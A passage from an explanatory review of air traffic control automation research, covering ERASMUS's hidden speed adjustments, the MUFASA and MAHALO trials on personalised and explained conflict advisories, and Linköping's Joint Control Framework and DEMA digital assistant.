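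The size of the benefit is less clear. The ERASMUS project's final report does not give the number of controllers who took part. It reports a workload reduction of about 19% for low and moderate traffic. For high traffic, the text also reports a reduction, but one table lists workload only as "maintained". In a further simulation, researchers recorded the eye movements of seven controllers. The solver had medium to large effects on how far their eyes jumped, how long they looked at aircraft and how they spread their attention. The researchers considered these effects consistent with lower workload. Eye movements are useful evidence because they do not depend on the controllers' own ratings, but seven people are a small sample.

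The project's best-known figures are its claims that the solver could remove up to 80% of conflicts and that controllers could then handle 70% more traffic. The 80% comes from computer simulations in which every aircraft had the necessary equipment. In one of these, 570 of 4,031 conflicts remained when the solver recalculated every three minutes, and 882 remained when it recalculated every five. With half the fleet equipped, the solver removed only 30 to 40% of conflicts, and in 2008 only 14% of aircraft could follow an arrival-time order. The 70% is an estimate based on the lower number of conflicts. The trials with controllers had shown only that they coped with 20% more traffic.

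Pilots, unlike controllers, saw every order. In a cockpit simulation in June 2008, they accepted 79% of the solver's orders and took an average of 104 seconds to deal with each one. They had few objections to speed changes of up to 3%, but they rejected 9 of the 22 orders for larger changes. The order to B exceeds 3%. The solver could instead slow B by 3% and speed up A by 3%, which would bring the closest approach to 6.3 miles, but then two crews would have to agree instead of one.

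### The case for hiding the action, and against it

The argument for hiding speed changes from the controller is that displaying them would add to her work. She would have to read, judge and remember each one, for conflicts that were still 15 minutes away and might never have needed her attention. Bainbridge had pointed out that checking a machine's decisions takes effort. The project also argued that the controller lost no authority, since she could still give any clearance she liked. Controllers generally accepted a machine that worked ahead of them in this way, partly because 20 minutes left plenty of time to recover if something went wrong.

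However, a controller can use her authority well only if she knows what she is overriding. The trials confirmed that controllers' clearances could work against solutions the solver was already carrying out. The controller at Überlingen could not see the machine's instructions either, but the ERASMUS designers withheld them on purpose.

Hidden action may also save the controller little attention when the aircraft still pass fairly close. In the trials, controllers stopped seeing a possible conflict only when they expected two aircraft to pass at least 15 to 20 miles apart. The solver often moved pairs beyond 15 miles, but A and B would have passed at 13.3 miles even if it had started 20 minutes ahead and used the whole speed band on both aircraft. The controller would have kept watching them, or solved the conflict a second time, because nobody had told her that the solver had dealt with it.

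The project's original theory was that doubtful pairs like this, in which a controller cannot yet tell whether she needs to act, take up much of her attention. An early experiment failed to confirm it. The project then stopped trying to measure doubt and measured workload and the number of clearances instead, so the trials show a benefit but do not establish that it arose for the reason the designers expected.

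Hidden messages also create a security problem. An attacker could send a forged speed order to cause a conflict. The controller does not see the real orders, so not having seen the forged one would not make her suspicious. The project rated this risk as unacceptable without countermeasures and recommended encryption, as well as training pilots to question a doubtful sender about the pilots' own flight. In the cockpit trial, pilots also disliked being unable to negotiate an order with the controller, who did not know it existed.

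When the project asked controllers whether they wanted to see which aircraft the solver was handling, about half said yes. Some feared that the display would leave them fewer ways to solve other conflicts, because they would have to avoid changing those flights. The problem exists without the display too, because a controller may unknowingly choose a solution that undoes the solver's.

The project team also foresaw the loss of skill that Bainbridge had described, and expected monitoring to use up some of the attention that the solver saved.

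Aviation Week's *Concept Will Be Implemented in European Single Sky* presented subliminal control as a way to handle the next decade's traffic. The project itself was more careful, naming the accuracy of trajectory prediction as the main risk to feasibility and leaving open who would be legally responsible for the machine's decisions. Routine use of such a system is hard to reconcile with SESAR's roadmap, which gives level 0 for 2030.

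For its 2020 scenario, ERASMUS had already moved from complete concealment towards a mode it called "supraliminal", in which controllers could see the machine's work. In an exercise in October 2008, experts tried a list of the remaining conflicts and a tool that proposed new headings and levels about eight minutes ahead. They accepted the list as an aid but rejected the proposals. They said that a controller must detect and analyse a conflict properly before she can solve it efficiently, and that it is easier for her to monitor a solution she has worked out herself.

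## Matching the controller's strategy or explaining the machine's in MUFASA and MAHALO

When controllers prefer their own solutions to a machine's, as the experts in the 2008 ERASMUS exercise did, designers can build a machine that proposes what the controller would have done, or let it propose something different and show the controller why. Two European research projects, MUFASA and its successor MAHALO, tested these approaches with working controllers. In both, the machine proposed a clearance and the controller made the final decision.

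### Strategic conformance

Strategic conformance is the degree to which a machine's way of solving problems appears to match that of the person using it. The definition comes from Westin (2017), *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of MUFASA. It refers to appearance because the controller sees only the advisory and has to guess at the reasoning behind it, much as she does with a colleague. A machine can therefore appear to share her strategy even when it reached the same solution by a very different method.

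The idea makes sense only if conflicts have several good solutions. For example, two aircraft of the same type might be flying at the same speed on paths that cross at right angles, and would collide if nobody acted. Under ICAO's right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way. Controllers often disregard this and turn whichever aircraft they prefer behind the other, because the conflict then needs little further monitoring. Some turn both aircraft slightly so that they share the detour. Turning one aircraft ahead of the other also works, though it adds miles and probably takes more attention. An optimising algorithm could choose any of these solutions, depending on how its designers weigh distance against fuel and other costs.

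Eurocontrol had already tried to build controllers' habits into a tool called CORA, which was to offer a ranked list of solutions typical of controllers as a group. But there was no guarantee that any of them would match an individual controller's preference. MUFASA avoided this problem by not using an algorithm.

### A machine that replayed the controllers' own solutions

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, took part. In the first week, they solved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenes that ran at four times normal speed. All aircraft had to stay at flight level 290, so the controllers could change only headings and speeds. Each scene contained one planned conflict and enough other traffic to disguise it. The researchers showed every scene four times, rotated and with new names for the exit points, so that the same conflict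 looked like a new one.

After a two-week break, the controllers returned to the same simulator, which now presented recorded solutions as advisories from an automated aid. Half the time, a controller saw her own earlier solution to that scene. The other half, she saw a colleague's solution that was also safe but moved a different aircraft or moved the same one differently. She had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory.

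| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories shown | 256 | 256 |
| Accepted | 192 (75.0%) | 145 (56.6%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The controllers also gave their own solutions higher ratings for agreement, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised them. (Another chapter of the thesis puts acceptance of own solutions at 76.2%.)

Traffic level affected acceptance almost as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busier scenes and 57.0% in the quieter ones. They may have had less time to find fault when they were busy. Westin, however, came to think that they were still judging the advisories properly and used the quieter scenes to try out alternatives.

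The trial also compared advisories that needed the controller's approval with advisories that took effect after 15 seconds unless she vetoed them. The choice between them made no difference, since controllers nearly always answered in time. We can therefore learn little from this result about what happens when a busy controller leaves an advisory unanswered.

The gap of 18 percentage points is good evidence that controllers can tell their own kind of solution from another, even when they think both come from a machine. However, the gap may partly reflect the quality of the solutions. Westin notes that the geometry of every planned conflict favoured some solutions over others. If most controllers found the better solution, then for most of them their own solution was the better one and the colleague's was less obvious. Some of the preference would then have been for the better solution, regardless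 of whose it was.

### Why controllers turned down their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own work, possibly because they distrusted machines. Westin tested this explanation with five experienced controllers by labelling some advisories as coming from another controller and others as coming from the automation. In questionnaires, the controllers slightly preferred the human adviser, but the label did not affect which advisories they accepted. They also accepted their own and other people's solutions equally often, so this small study did not reproduce MUFASA's main result. In a third study, nine trainees slightly preferred their own solutions.

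The other explanation is that controllers do not solve the same conflict the same way every time. Westin re-examined the manual solutions from all three studies and counted participants as consistent if they did the same thing in at least three of four repetitions. Controllers were consistent in their broad choices, such as whether to move one aircraft or both, or whether to send an aircraft ahead of the other or behind it. Few were consistent in whether they used heading or speed, or in which direction they turned. In MUFASA, each replay came from a single earlier run, so a controller may have seen a solution she had used once and had not much liked.

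An agent that handles its own flights next to a controller could also use her habits to predict what she will do. In the case of aircraft A and B, if the agent knew that she nearly always sends the later aircraft behind the earlier one, it could leave A alone and expect her to move B. Westin's analysis suggests that a machine could learn such a habit from past solutions. But the timing of controllers' actions varied greatly, both between controllers and between one controller's repetitions, so the agent still could not predict when she would act.

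### One picture for the controller and the machine

MAHALO, which ended in November 2022, replaced the replays with models that computed advisories. The project studied whether a machine should match the controller's strategy, explain its own, or do both. It planned to use one picture of the traffic, the solution space diagram, for both purposes. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) describes this diagram, which researchers had developed to help controllers find solutions. MUFASA's participants had worked with a simplified version.

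The diagram belongs to one aircraft and shows every heading and speed that it could fly. It marks in colour those that would lead to a loss of separation if the other aircraft carried on as before. For aircraft B, the test is whether B's motion relative to A points too nearly at A:

$$\left|\,\text{direction of }(v_B - v_A)\;-\;\text{direction from B to A}\,\right| < \arcsin\frac{5}{D}$$

Here *v*A and *v*B are the velocities of the two aircraft, each with a speed and a direction, and *D* is the distance between them in miles. All velocities of B that meet this condition form a triangle on the diagram. The triangle's position depends on A's velocity, and B's minimum and maximum speeds cut it off at both ends.

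A and B start 116 miles apart, so the right-hand side is 2.5 degrees. B's relative motion points 1.4 degrees away from A, which puts B's current velocity inside the triangle. If A is coming from the left, B at 480 knots has to turn at least 2.1 degrees left to pass 5 miles behind A, or at least 7.7 degrees right to pass 5 miles ahead. All headings in between are forbidden. B can also leave the triangle by slowing to about 462 knots, which was the solver's answer in the ERASMUS example. The diagram shows that passing behind takes a much smaller turn, but it doesn't recommend any of these options, and the controller makes the choice.

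A neural network can take the same diagram as input in the form of an image. This is useful because the controller can look at the same image. However, the diagram does not show changes of level, which Nunes and colleagues call the most common way to solve en-route conflicts. It also shows only the turn that avoids the other aircraft, not when to turn back towards the route. The original version did not show the desired heading or the time left before separation was lost, though designers can add these with lines and colours.

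A display also influences the solutions people choose. When Westin gave his nine trainees a fuller version of the diagram, which showed the whole triangle instead of a ring of headings, they used speed changes more. The solutions they had worked out earlier with the simpler version then suited them less well. A machine that has learned a controller's preferences on one display may therefore have to relearn them when the display changes.

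### How MAHALO built its advisers

MAHALO aimed to learn each controller's preferences by supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers. The examples were pictures of conflicts, and the answers were what the controller had done. The model, a convolutional neural network (a type suited to images), took a solution space diagram of 128 by 64 pixels as input and sorted the conflict into a category such as "turn aircraft A 11 to 15 degrees to the right".

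An earlier experiment with twelve novices, by van Rooijen and colleagues, gave reason to expect this to work. As Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, models trained on one person predicted that person's solutions better than models trained on the whole group. The individual models did best for people who were consistent.

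With professional controllers, the personal models failed for lack of data. Each controller had solved six conflicts six times by hand, which gave only 36 examples. The team therefore drew up each personal model by looking for patterns in that controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Only the group model, meant to represent controllers' common preferences, learned from examples. It had 720 in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, including the Italian data. The "personalised" advisories in MAHALO's main experiment were therefore closer to MUFASA's replays, cleaned up by researchers, than to advice from a machine that had learned a controller's style.

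The third adviser ignored controllers' preferences. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a score, in this case one that rewarded keeping aircraft separated and close to their routes. The program adjusted the settings of a conventional conflict-solving algorithm instead of choosing headings itself. That algorithm treats aircraft like electric charges, so other aircraft repel the one it is steering and the destination attracts it. The main settings were how far apart the aircraft should pass and how far ahead the algorithm should look.

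Nunes and colleagues had also described a hybrid adviser that would weigh a controller's preferences against efficiency. They considered this the best approach in principle, but it was not one of the three types that MAHALO compared in its trials.

### The trials in Italy and Sweden

MAHALO's publications differ on whether 34, 35 or 36 controllers took part. The main analysis covers 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers first solved the conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that did the routine work, such as taking over flights and clearing climbs and descents. When the agent detected a conflict, it proposed a new heading for one of the two aircraft.

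The controller could accept the heading, adjust it slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. In Sweden, she could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. The Italian version did not have this option, so the machine always decided which aircraft would move.

Each controller worked through 18 runs, one for each combination of two conflicts, three advisers and three levels of explanation. The aircraft's tracks met at 68 degrees in one conflict and 134 degrees in the other. At the lowest level of explanation, the controller saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest added a short text that explained the solution and gave the distance at which the aircraft would pass.

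Before the trials, Nunes and colleagues had predicted that controllers would accept personal advisories more readily than optimised ones, and that explanations would raise acceptance as well. The controllers' ratings of how far they agreed with the advisories did not follow a single pattern:

| | Tracks meeting at 68 degrees | Tracks meeting at 134 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Optimised rated above personal and group | No significant difference between advisers |
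| Sweden | Personal and optimised rated above group | Personal and group rated above optimised |

Acceptance was similarly mixed. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers mostly accepted optimised advisories unchanged and made small changes to the others. In Sweden, controllers mostly accepted personal advisories unchanged in both conflicts and often altered the optimised ones.

In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers changed the planned passing distance by an average of 0.54 miles when the advisory was optimised, 1.52 miles when it came from the group model and 1.62 miles when it was personal. The order was reversed in the Swedish 68-degree conflict, where the average change was 2.02 miles for optimised advisories, 1.45 for group and 0.70 for personal ones, although no two of these Swedish averages differed significantly.

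The results on the other measures were weaker. Workload varied with the type of adviser only in the Italian 134-degree conflict, where it rose as advisories became less personal, but again no two types differed significantly. In one of the four cases, controllers answered personal advisories faster than group ones. Their ratings of how well they understood the advisories varied in Sweden but not in Italy, and the team could not identify which conditions differed. The project's research question also included trust, but none of the seven measures in the main analysis measured it.

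Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable. The official project summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, states more cautiously that the direction of the effect varied. The results support the summary, since personalised advisories did well in Sweden, but controllers in Italy rated them below non-personalised ones for one conflict.

### Why "personal" and "optimal" were hard to define

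The personal models were the least stable of the three. A few controllers solved a conflict almost identically each time, but most varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how far apart the aircraft passed. When a controller's six solutions differed, the researchers had to decide which features were typical of the controller and which were chance. An advisory could move the same aircraft the controller would have moved, but come earlier than she would have acted.

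The meaning of "optimal" was no more stable, because the team had given the program different options in the two countries. In Italy, the optimised advisory came 20 seconds into the run, with a turn of about 15 degrees and a passing distance of 6.6 or 7.7 miles, depending on the conflict. In Sweden, it came after 96 to 114 seconds, with a target passing distance of about 10.5 miles. That is more than twice the required minimum, even though the program was supposed to keep aircraft close to their routes. The Italian and Swedish controllers were therefore judging quite different advisories under the same name. In some cases, the optimised advisory also happened to resemble a controller's personal one.

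Because of these differences, the team looked at passing distance separately. They split the controllers in each country into two halves by how close their usual passing distance was to the one in the optimised advisory. The closer half generally responded better. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with full explanation, the typical controller in the closer half left the passing distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. In the matching Swedish case, the changes were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

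This is MAHALO's most useful result, but it comes from groups of seven or nine people that the researchers formed after the trials. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts gave 84 comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance. Eleven did, and ten of those favoured the half with the closer preference. Chance would not easily produce that many, but the result is not a precise estimate of the effect.

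A preferred passing distance is also much easier to build into a machine than a whole style. The designers could let each controller set the distance and leave the rest of the solution to an optimiser. Westin and colleagues suggest something like this as the next step. For A and B, the same program would then give a controller who prefers 8 miles a larger turn than one who is content with 6.

### What the explanations added

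Explanations had no significant overall effect in MAHALO. Where there was a tendency, controllers accepted and agreed with advisories less when they saw more explanation. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement rose with more explanation for group advisories but fell for personal and optimised ones.

Westin and colleagues offer a plausible reason why explanations can lower acceptance. Both the diagram and the text showed the controller how far apart the aircraft would pass under the machine's plan. Someone who usually keeps 9 miles might accept a heading line that looks about right, but if she reads that the aircraft will pass at 6.6 miles, she sees a difference she would otherwise have missed. The explanation has then worked, although acceptance goes down. CORDIS makes the same point with the hypothetical case of a machine that gives bad advice, which a good explanation should make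 controllers less willing to follow.

Acceptance is therefore a poor test of an explanation. A better test would include some advisories with hidden faults and count how many the controller caught. MAHALO varied how personal and how transparent the advisories were, but it did not deliberately vary whether they were right, which weakens one of the project's conclusions. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, found the greatest benefit when an advisory matched the controller and came with little explanation, and inferred that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing. But the controller is there partly because the system may be wrong, so she needs some way to detect its errors.

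The European project TAPAS, which held its trials with staff of the Spanish air navigation company ENAIRE, looked at explanation in terms of how much time users have. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two prototypes, one for flow managers, who work a day ahead to keep the number of flights entering a sector within what its controllers can handle, and one for executive controllers, who have minutes to act.

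The flow-management prototype used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to decide how long to delay each flight on the ground. Because nobody can read the network's reasoning directly, the team trained a decision tree to imitate it. The tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, so it can be used to list the reasons for a given delay and those that would have favoured a different one. These reasons explain the network's decisions only as far as the tree imitates it correctly.

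The flow managers found the tool useful but thought it gave them too much information. They did not need a step-by-step account of how the program reached its solution, though they thought one would help in training and certification. They wanted to know what a solution would do to each sector, but the program explained the solution flight by flight. The program also solved overloads in several sectors at once, and they could only accept or reject the whole package. They were willing to let the machine take the initiative without many explanations if it proved effective over time. They already trusted a Eurocontrol program that allocates delays automatically, although they could not see how it worked.

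The TAPAS prototype for controllers was trained with reinforcement learning on a year of traffic from Barcelona's en-route sectors, including the clearances controllers had given. Every 30 seconds, it worked out changes of level, heading or speed, or a direct route to a later waypoint. The team deliberately gave it no component to explain its reasoning. It displayed the predicted conflict, how serious it was and whether an earlier clearance had caused it, along with a ranked list of clearances. Valle and colleagues considered this enough for work in which reading takes time away from the traffic. The team first put the display on a second screen, then moved it onto the radar screen, which the experts found very useful.

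A third project, ARTIMATION, compared styles of explanation. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 professional controllers and 10 students spent an hour solving conflicts with a machine's help. They saw only the chosen solution in one condition, a heat map of where the possible solutions lay in another, and the reasons presented as a short story built from the data in the third. The professionals were less optimistic than the students that these displays would improve performance. Participants saw more use for explanations in planning and other work without time pressure.

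This agrees with what TAPAS found, and it limits how much any display can help a controller with a conflict a few minutes away. It is also not settled which explanations such a controller would want, and Project Bluebird's transparency studies in Britain are also examining this question. MAHALO's guidelines recommend letting controllers decide what to see and when, and suggest that the planned passing distance may be enough under time pressure.

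### Is there any point in copying the controller?

Westin takes seriously two objections to a machine that proposes what the controller would have done anyway. Such a machine seems to add nothing, and if it has learned from her past solutions, it may also have learned her mistakes.

His answer to the second is that designers can copy good habits, such as turning the slower aircraft behind the faster one, and leave out bad ones. A machine also applies a rule the same way every time, while a tired controller may not. Researchers in other fields have found that models of an expert's judgement can be more reliable than the expert for this reason, though such models perform poorly when factors they leave out matter. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original idea. Once designers remove the habits they disapprove of, the machine matches an improved version of the controller, and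 somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement.

Westin points out that a familiar solution saves time even if the controller would have found it herself, because she can check it quickly and turn to something else. This partly answers Bainbridge's objection about the effort of checking. In MUFASA, however, the saving was one second per advisory, and the trial did not measure whether controllers did anything useful with it. CORDIS warns that advisories may even add work, since the controller has to compare each one with her own plan.

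Westin also suggests that matching may be useful mainly at first. A new system could start with familiar solutions and gradually move towards more efficient ones as controllers get used to it. He recognises the risk that controllers may come to trust a machine because it resembles them, whether or not its solutions are good. MUFASA shows how this could happen, since its "automation" won more acceptance even though it could not solve conflicts.

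Matching the machine's advice to the controller's strategy also makes it less useful as a safety check. Two people can usefully check each other's work because they may notice different things. If the planner always made the same mistakes as the executive, her agreement would give the executive no new information. Likewise, a machine that has learned to reproduce a controller's judgement will be most convincing when the controller is making one of her usual mistakes.

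The most promising reply is that a machine able to predict a controller's preferred solution, as matching requires, can also detect when that solution is poor, propose another and explain what is wrong with the first. MAHALO's guidelines recommend that the system look for the best solution, take the controller's preferences into account where it can, and explain itself when it departs from them. Explanations would then appear only when the system and the controller disagree. None of the trials tested such a system, and it would need the reliable personal model that MAHALO could not train.

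Even a reliable model could go out of date, partly because its advice could change how controllers work. MAHALO's advisories always moved one aircraft, although some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. According to CORDIS, advisories can push people towards the machine's way of solving a conflict. If the model kept learning from what controllers did after seeing its advice, the decisions it learned from would gradually come to reflect that advice.

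Controllers also work in pairs and relieve each other during the day. Westin accepts that teams have good reasons to train people towards a common style, since each has to understand what the other is doing. If an executive controller who prefers 9 miles between aircraft hands over to a colleague who prefers 6, a personalised machine will start giving different advice for the same traffic while the newcomer is still building up her picture of it.

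## Who acts when in the Joint Control Framework and Sweden's digital assistant

MUFASA and MAHALO tested what a machine should advise and how much it should explain. When it gives advice also matters, because even good advice is little use to a controller who is busy with another conflict. A group at Linköping University in Sweden lists MAHALO among its projects on its web page, *Human-AI/Automation Joint Control*. The group has developed the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing who does what and when (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020, *A framework for describing interaction*).

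Scales like the National Research Council's ten levels describe how one person and one machine divide a task. Lundberg and Johansson object that real control rooms contain several automated systems, added over the years and often poorly connected. They add that the operator may act on the traffic at the same time as one of these systems. Their framework therefore starts with process mapping, in which the analyst lists who is controlling what. A controller with two aircraft begins with two processes, and much of her work is to combine them into one plan. The analyst then works out the level of thinking at which each person or machine operates, and puts everything they do on one timeline.

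### The six levels

The framework has six "levels of autonomy in cognitive control". The top two concern why something is done, the middle two what is done, and the bottom two how. Lundberg and Johansson took them from three older theories that used similar levels under different names. They called level 5 "effects", and their group later called it "goals" in its work on en-route control.

Here are the levels for aircraft A and B, which are flying at flight level 360 towards the same crossing point. The controller handles A and the agent handles B.

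| Level | Controller | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames: what kind of situation is this? | Two aircraft in conflict | Two aircraft in conflict |
| 5. Goals: what result is wanted? | Separation without needless delay | Separation without needless delay |
| 4. Values: how do the goals trade off? | Safety first; a short climb is an acceptable cost | Safety first; a short climb is an acceptable cost |
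| 3. Generic plan: which reusable solution? | Climb one of the two | Climb one of the two |
| 2. Implementation: how does it fit this traffic? | Climb A to 370 after a third flight has passed | Climb B to 370 at once |
| 1. Physical: what is where, and who does what? | Reads positions and levels; speaks to A's pilot | Reads positions and levels; sends B a message |

The controller and the agent agree down to level 3, but the two climbs still put A and B in conflict at flight level 370. They need to agree at level 2 on which aircraft will climb. Matching the agent's strategy to the controller's would not have helped, since they already have the same one.

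Different strategies can be harmless. If the agent turned B behind A while the controller climbed A, they would differ at level 3, but the only consequence would be an unnecessary manoeuvre. In MAHALO, a controller liked to keep 9 miles between aircraft, while a program planned for 6.6 miles. They had the same goal but differed at level 4, on how much extra separation justified a longer detour.

The levels also help show who is allowed to decide what. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, studied a design for managing drones over a city, in which drones fly freely and the controller draws temporary no-fly zones. If an ambulance helicopter approaches, the controller might prefer to reserve a tube of airspace for it. But if the designers never included tubes, their choice of frame at level 6 limits her plans at level 3, and she cannot order a tube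 whatever her formal authority.

### Writing the work down as a score

The timeline is called the Score because it looks like sheet music. It has six horizontal lines, one for each level, and time runs from left to right. The analyst marks perception points (where someone takes in information), decision points and action points. Each process gets its own set of lines, so a reader can compare what the controller and the machine were doing at the same moment.

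Lundberg and Johansson drew a Score of a landing clearance in a tower simulator. The controller reads the aircraft's position on the radar (level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (level 6). She checks the wind (1), decides that it fits the plan for the landing (3) and reports it to the pilot (1). Then she looks along the runway (1), judges that it is clear (2), decides that the aircraft can land (6) and tells the pilot to proceed (3).

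In this Score, all the information reaches the controller at level 1, and she has to work out for herself what it means. More advanced automation can reverse the problem. If it presents only a conclusion, such as "the sector is congested", she has to work down through the levels to find out which aircraft that conclusion is based on.

A Score for A and B might look like this, with the levels in brackets. The clock starts when A is 80 miles from the crossing point.

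| Time | Controller | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | Sees A and B (1) and recognises a conflict (6) | |
| 0:40 | Decides to climb A after a third flight has passed (3, 2) | |
| 1:00 | | Reads both cleared levels (1) and identifies a conflict (6) |
| 1:10 | | Decides to climb B (3, 2) and sends the clearance (1) |
| 3:00 | Tells A's pilot by radio to climb to 370 (1) | |
| 3:20 | Enters the clearance in the computer (1) | Reads that both aircraft now have clearances to 370 (1) |
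| 9:54 | A and B lose separation if nobody acts again | A and B lose separation if nobody acts again |

From 0:40 to 3:00, the controller has a plan but has done nothing that the agent could detect. From 1:10 onwards, the agent has acted, but the controller has no perception point at which she learns of it. A designer could close the first gap by letting the controller mark A as the aircraft she intends to move, without saying when, or the second by having the system highlight B's new clearance until she has looked at it. In this case, more than six minutes remain to repair the mistake, but the controller and the agent again have to settle who will act.

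### A description is not a safety case

A Score shows only one order of events. If the controller and the agent each look, decide and act once, their six steps can fall in 20 different orders. Suppose each leaves its own aircraft alone if the other's clearance is already visible when it looks. This works in only two of the 20 orders, those in which one side finishes before the other looks. In the remaining 18, both aircraft climb. The orders are not equally likely, but drawing one successful Score does not rule out the others. If both sides had to look again just before acting, and every clearance became visible immediately, both aircraft could climb only if the two sides acted at the same instant.

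To show that an arrangement is safe, researchers would also need to know how often each order occurs and how often a controller misses something on her screen, which the Score cannot show. Lundberg and Johansson acknowledged that nobody had yet used the framework through a complete design cycle, and that they had not measured how much effort it takes to use compared with other methods.

Some Scores contain measured times. In the drone study, the researchers took them from a recording of their simulator. An operator fast-forwarded the planned traffic, found where two delivery services would conflict, and separated them with no-fly zones and different heights. This took 3 minutes and 23 seconds. In the original scenario, the operator dealt with the conflicts only after they had occurred, so the researchers moved the whole task to before takeoff while analysing the timing.

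Other Scores are based on memory and judgement. For *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains* (2024), Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues asked experienced operators to describe a difficult but ordinary situation. In the en-route case, a controller solves a conflict and turns to other work, including a request for a direct route. The conflict then comes back and a conflict detection tool displays it, but the controller notices it only four to five minutes later and acts just in time to keep the aircraft separated. The participants reconstructed this episode in a workshop, and the researchers warn that exact timing was not their focus, so the delay is not a measurement.

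The episode should still make designers wary of solving such problems with another alarm, because the information was already on the screen. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues think stronger highlighting alone would not be enough, partly because it can disturb the controller's way of scanning the traffic. They suggest combining gentler visual cues with automation that adapts to what she is doing. Lundberg's university page, *Jonas Lundberg*, lists a 2026 article on such a design for a conflict detection display.

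The researchers also point out that, at level 6, the agent may group aircraft differently from the controller, who groups them according to what she thinks is going on. She might see A and a third aircraft as one problem because one is catching up with the other, while the agent groups only A and B. In the worst case, they write, the controller and the agent can then work against each other.

### When an agent should ask for help

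An agent that handles traffic by itself will sometimes reach the limits of its rules or its authority. If it handed over the problem only after failing, the controller would have to take over late, as Bainbridge warned. To avoid this, the Linköping group proposes the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, in which the agent requests a decision early and can continue without one.

The group's example is a conflict between two aircraft at the same level whose tracks cross at a shallow angle. The agent's best solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would take it closer to the next sector than the usual limit of 2.5 miles from the border, which is half the separation minimum. A left turn needs no permission but makes the flight longer. The agent has no authority to negotiate with the neighbouring controller, so it has to consider asking its own controller.

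The digital assistant first weighs the benefit of asking the controller against the risk of overloading her. If she is too busy, it turns the aircraft left without asking.

If the agent does ask, it starts from the last moment at which the right turn would still work and subtracts a fixed period for the controller to think. This gives the latest moment for the question. There is also an earliest moment, because a question about a distant conflict may turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the turn has to start within eight minutes, the controller gets two minutes to answer, and the agent may not ask during the first three. The agent must then ask between minute three and minute six, and it looks for a quiet moment in that window. Because the thinking time is always the same, the controller knows how long she has.

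The last choice is the level of detail. In this design, the agent mostly works at levels 1 to 3, on positions and solutions, and the controller at levels 4 to 6, on goals and trade-offs. The agent should tell her, for example, that a shorter route is available if the neighbouring sector accepts an aircraft close to the border, and that no other traffic is in the way. She decides whether to ask the neighbour, and the agent turns her answer into a clearance. If the agent asked her to approve a particular heading, she would have to study the traffic to find out why it chose that heading. The designers fix the level in advance so that she always gets the same kind of question.

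If she refuses or does not answer, the aircraft turns left. This uses more fuel but does not reduce safety, and the group restricts the design to situations where that is true. Urgent problems still need alarms and emergency procedures.

The design depends on two abilities that the group assumed but did not demonstrate. First, the agent has to estimate how busy the controller is, for example from her eye movements and her use of the system. But Lundberg and Johansson had already noted that a machine that tracks only gaze can fail to tell different tasks apart. Second, the agent has to detect when it has reached its own limits. The group argues that the controller need not monitor the agent because it will consult her when necessary, but it will not consult her about a problem it fails to detect. No such agent existed, so the simulated aircraft followed a script, and the group did not test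 the design with controllers at that stage.

### Three versions of a Swedish assistant

The group later showed controllers a variant of this design. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes DEMA, which Linköping University developed with the Swedish air navigation company LFV in response to growing traffic and a predicted staff shortage. *Digital Tower Assistant Functionality and Design* (Lundin Palmerius, Henriksson and colleagues) describes a forerunner for control towers, designed through workshops with controllers for people who run two small airports remotely at the same time.

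The DEMA study took one day. Three air traffic control experts attended in person. One had 25 years of experience, including approach and tower control, and another had 35 years, mostly in radar control. The third had trained as a controller but had never worked as one. A fourth took part online and contributed less, and a fifth joined for the design session.

Two of the controllers tried the first two versions of DEMA while the others watched and commented. They used UTM CITY, a simulator the group had developed for drone traffic. For these trials, it showed an ordinary sector with the routes and the places where aircraft would come into conflict. DEMA communicated through text windows. It followed workflows the researchers had prepared and did not learn from data. Every window had a timer, and if the controller did nothing before it ran out, DEMA took a default action.

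In DEMA-1, the assistant contacted the controller from another sector to agree on a route close to her sector's border. The participants considered this workable but thought it showed too much detail, because the traffic was in somebody else's sector and they did not need to know about it.

In DEMA-2, the assistant asked to take over one flight that crossed the paths of three others, and to solve all the conflicts between them. The participants found this problematic, mainly because the traffic was coupled. If DEMA plans to send its flight behind one of the other three, and that aircraft's pilot then asks for a different route, the plan may no longer work. The participants could not tell whether DEMA would then choose a new solution or hand the flight back. The controller therefore has to be careful with all four aircraft after delegating one.

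The controllers also feared losing their skills if DEMA solved most conflicts and returned only the hard ones, which is Bainbridge's old objection. DEMA-2 showed them the traffic in their own sector, which they would already know, but to decide whether to delegate the flight, they needed to know what the assistant would take into account and how it would respond if other aircraft changed their plans. MAHALO's explanations would not have provided this information, because they described one solution after the machine had chosen it, not how the machine would behave in cases that had not yet come up.

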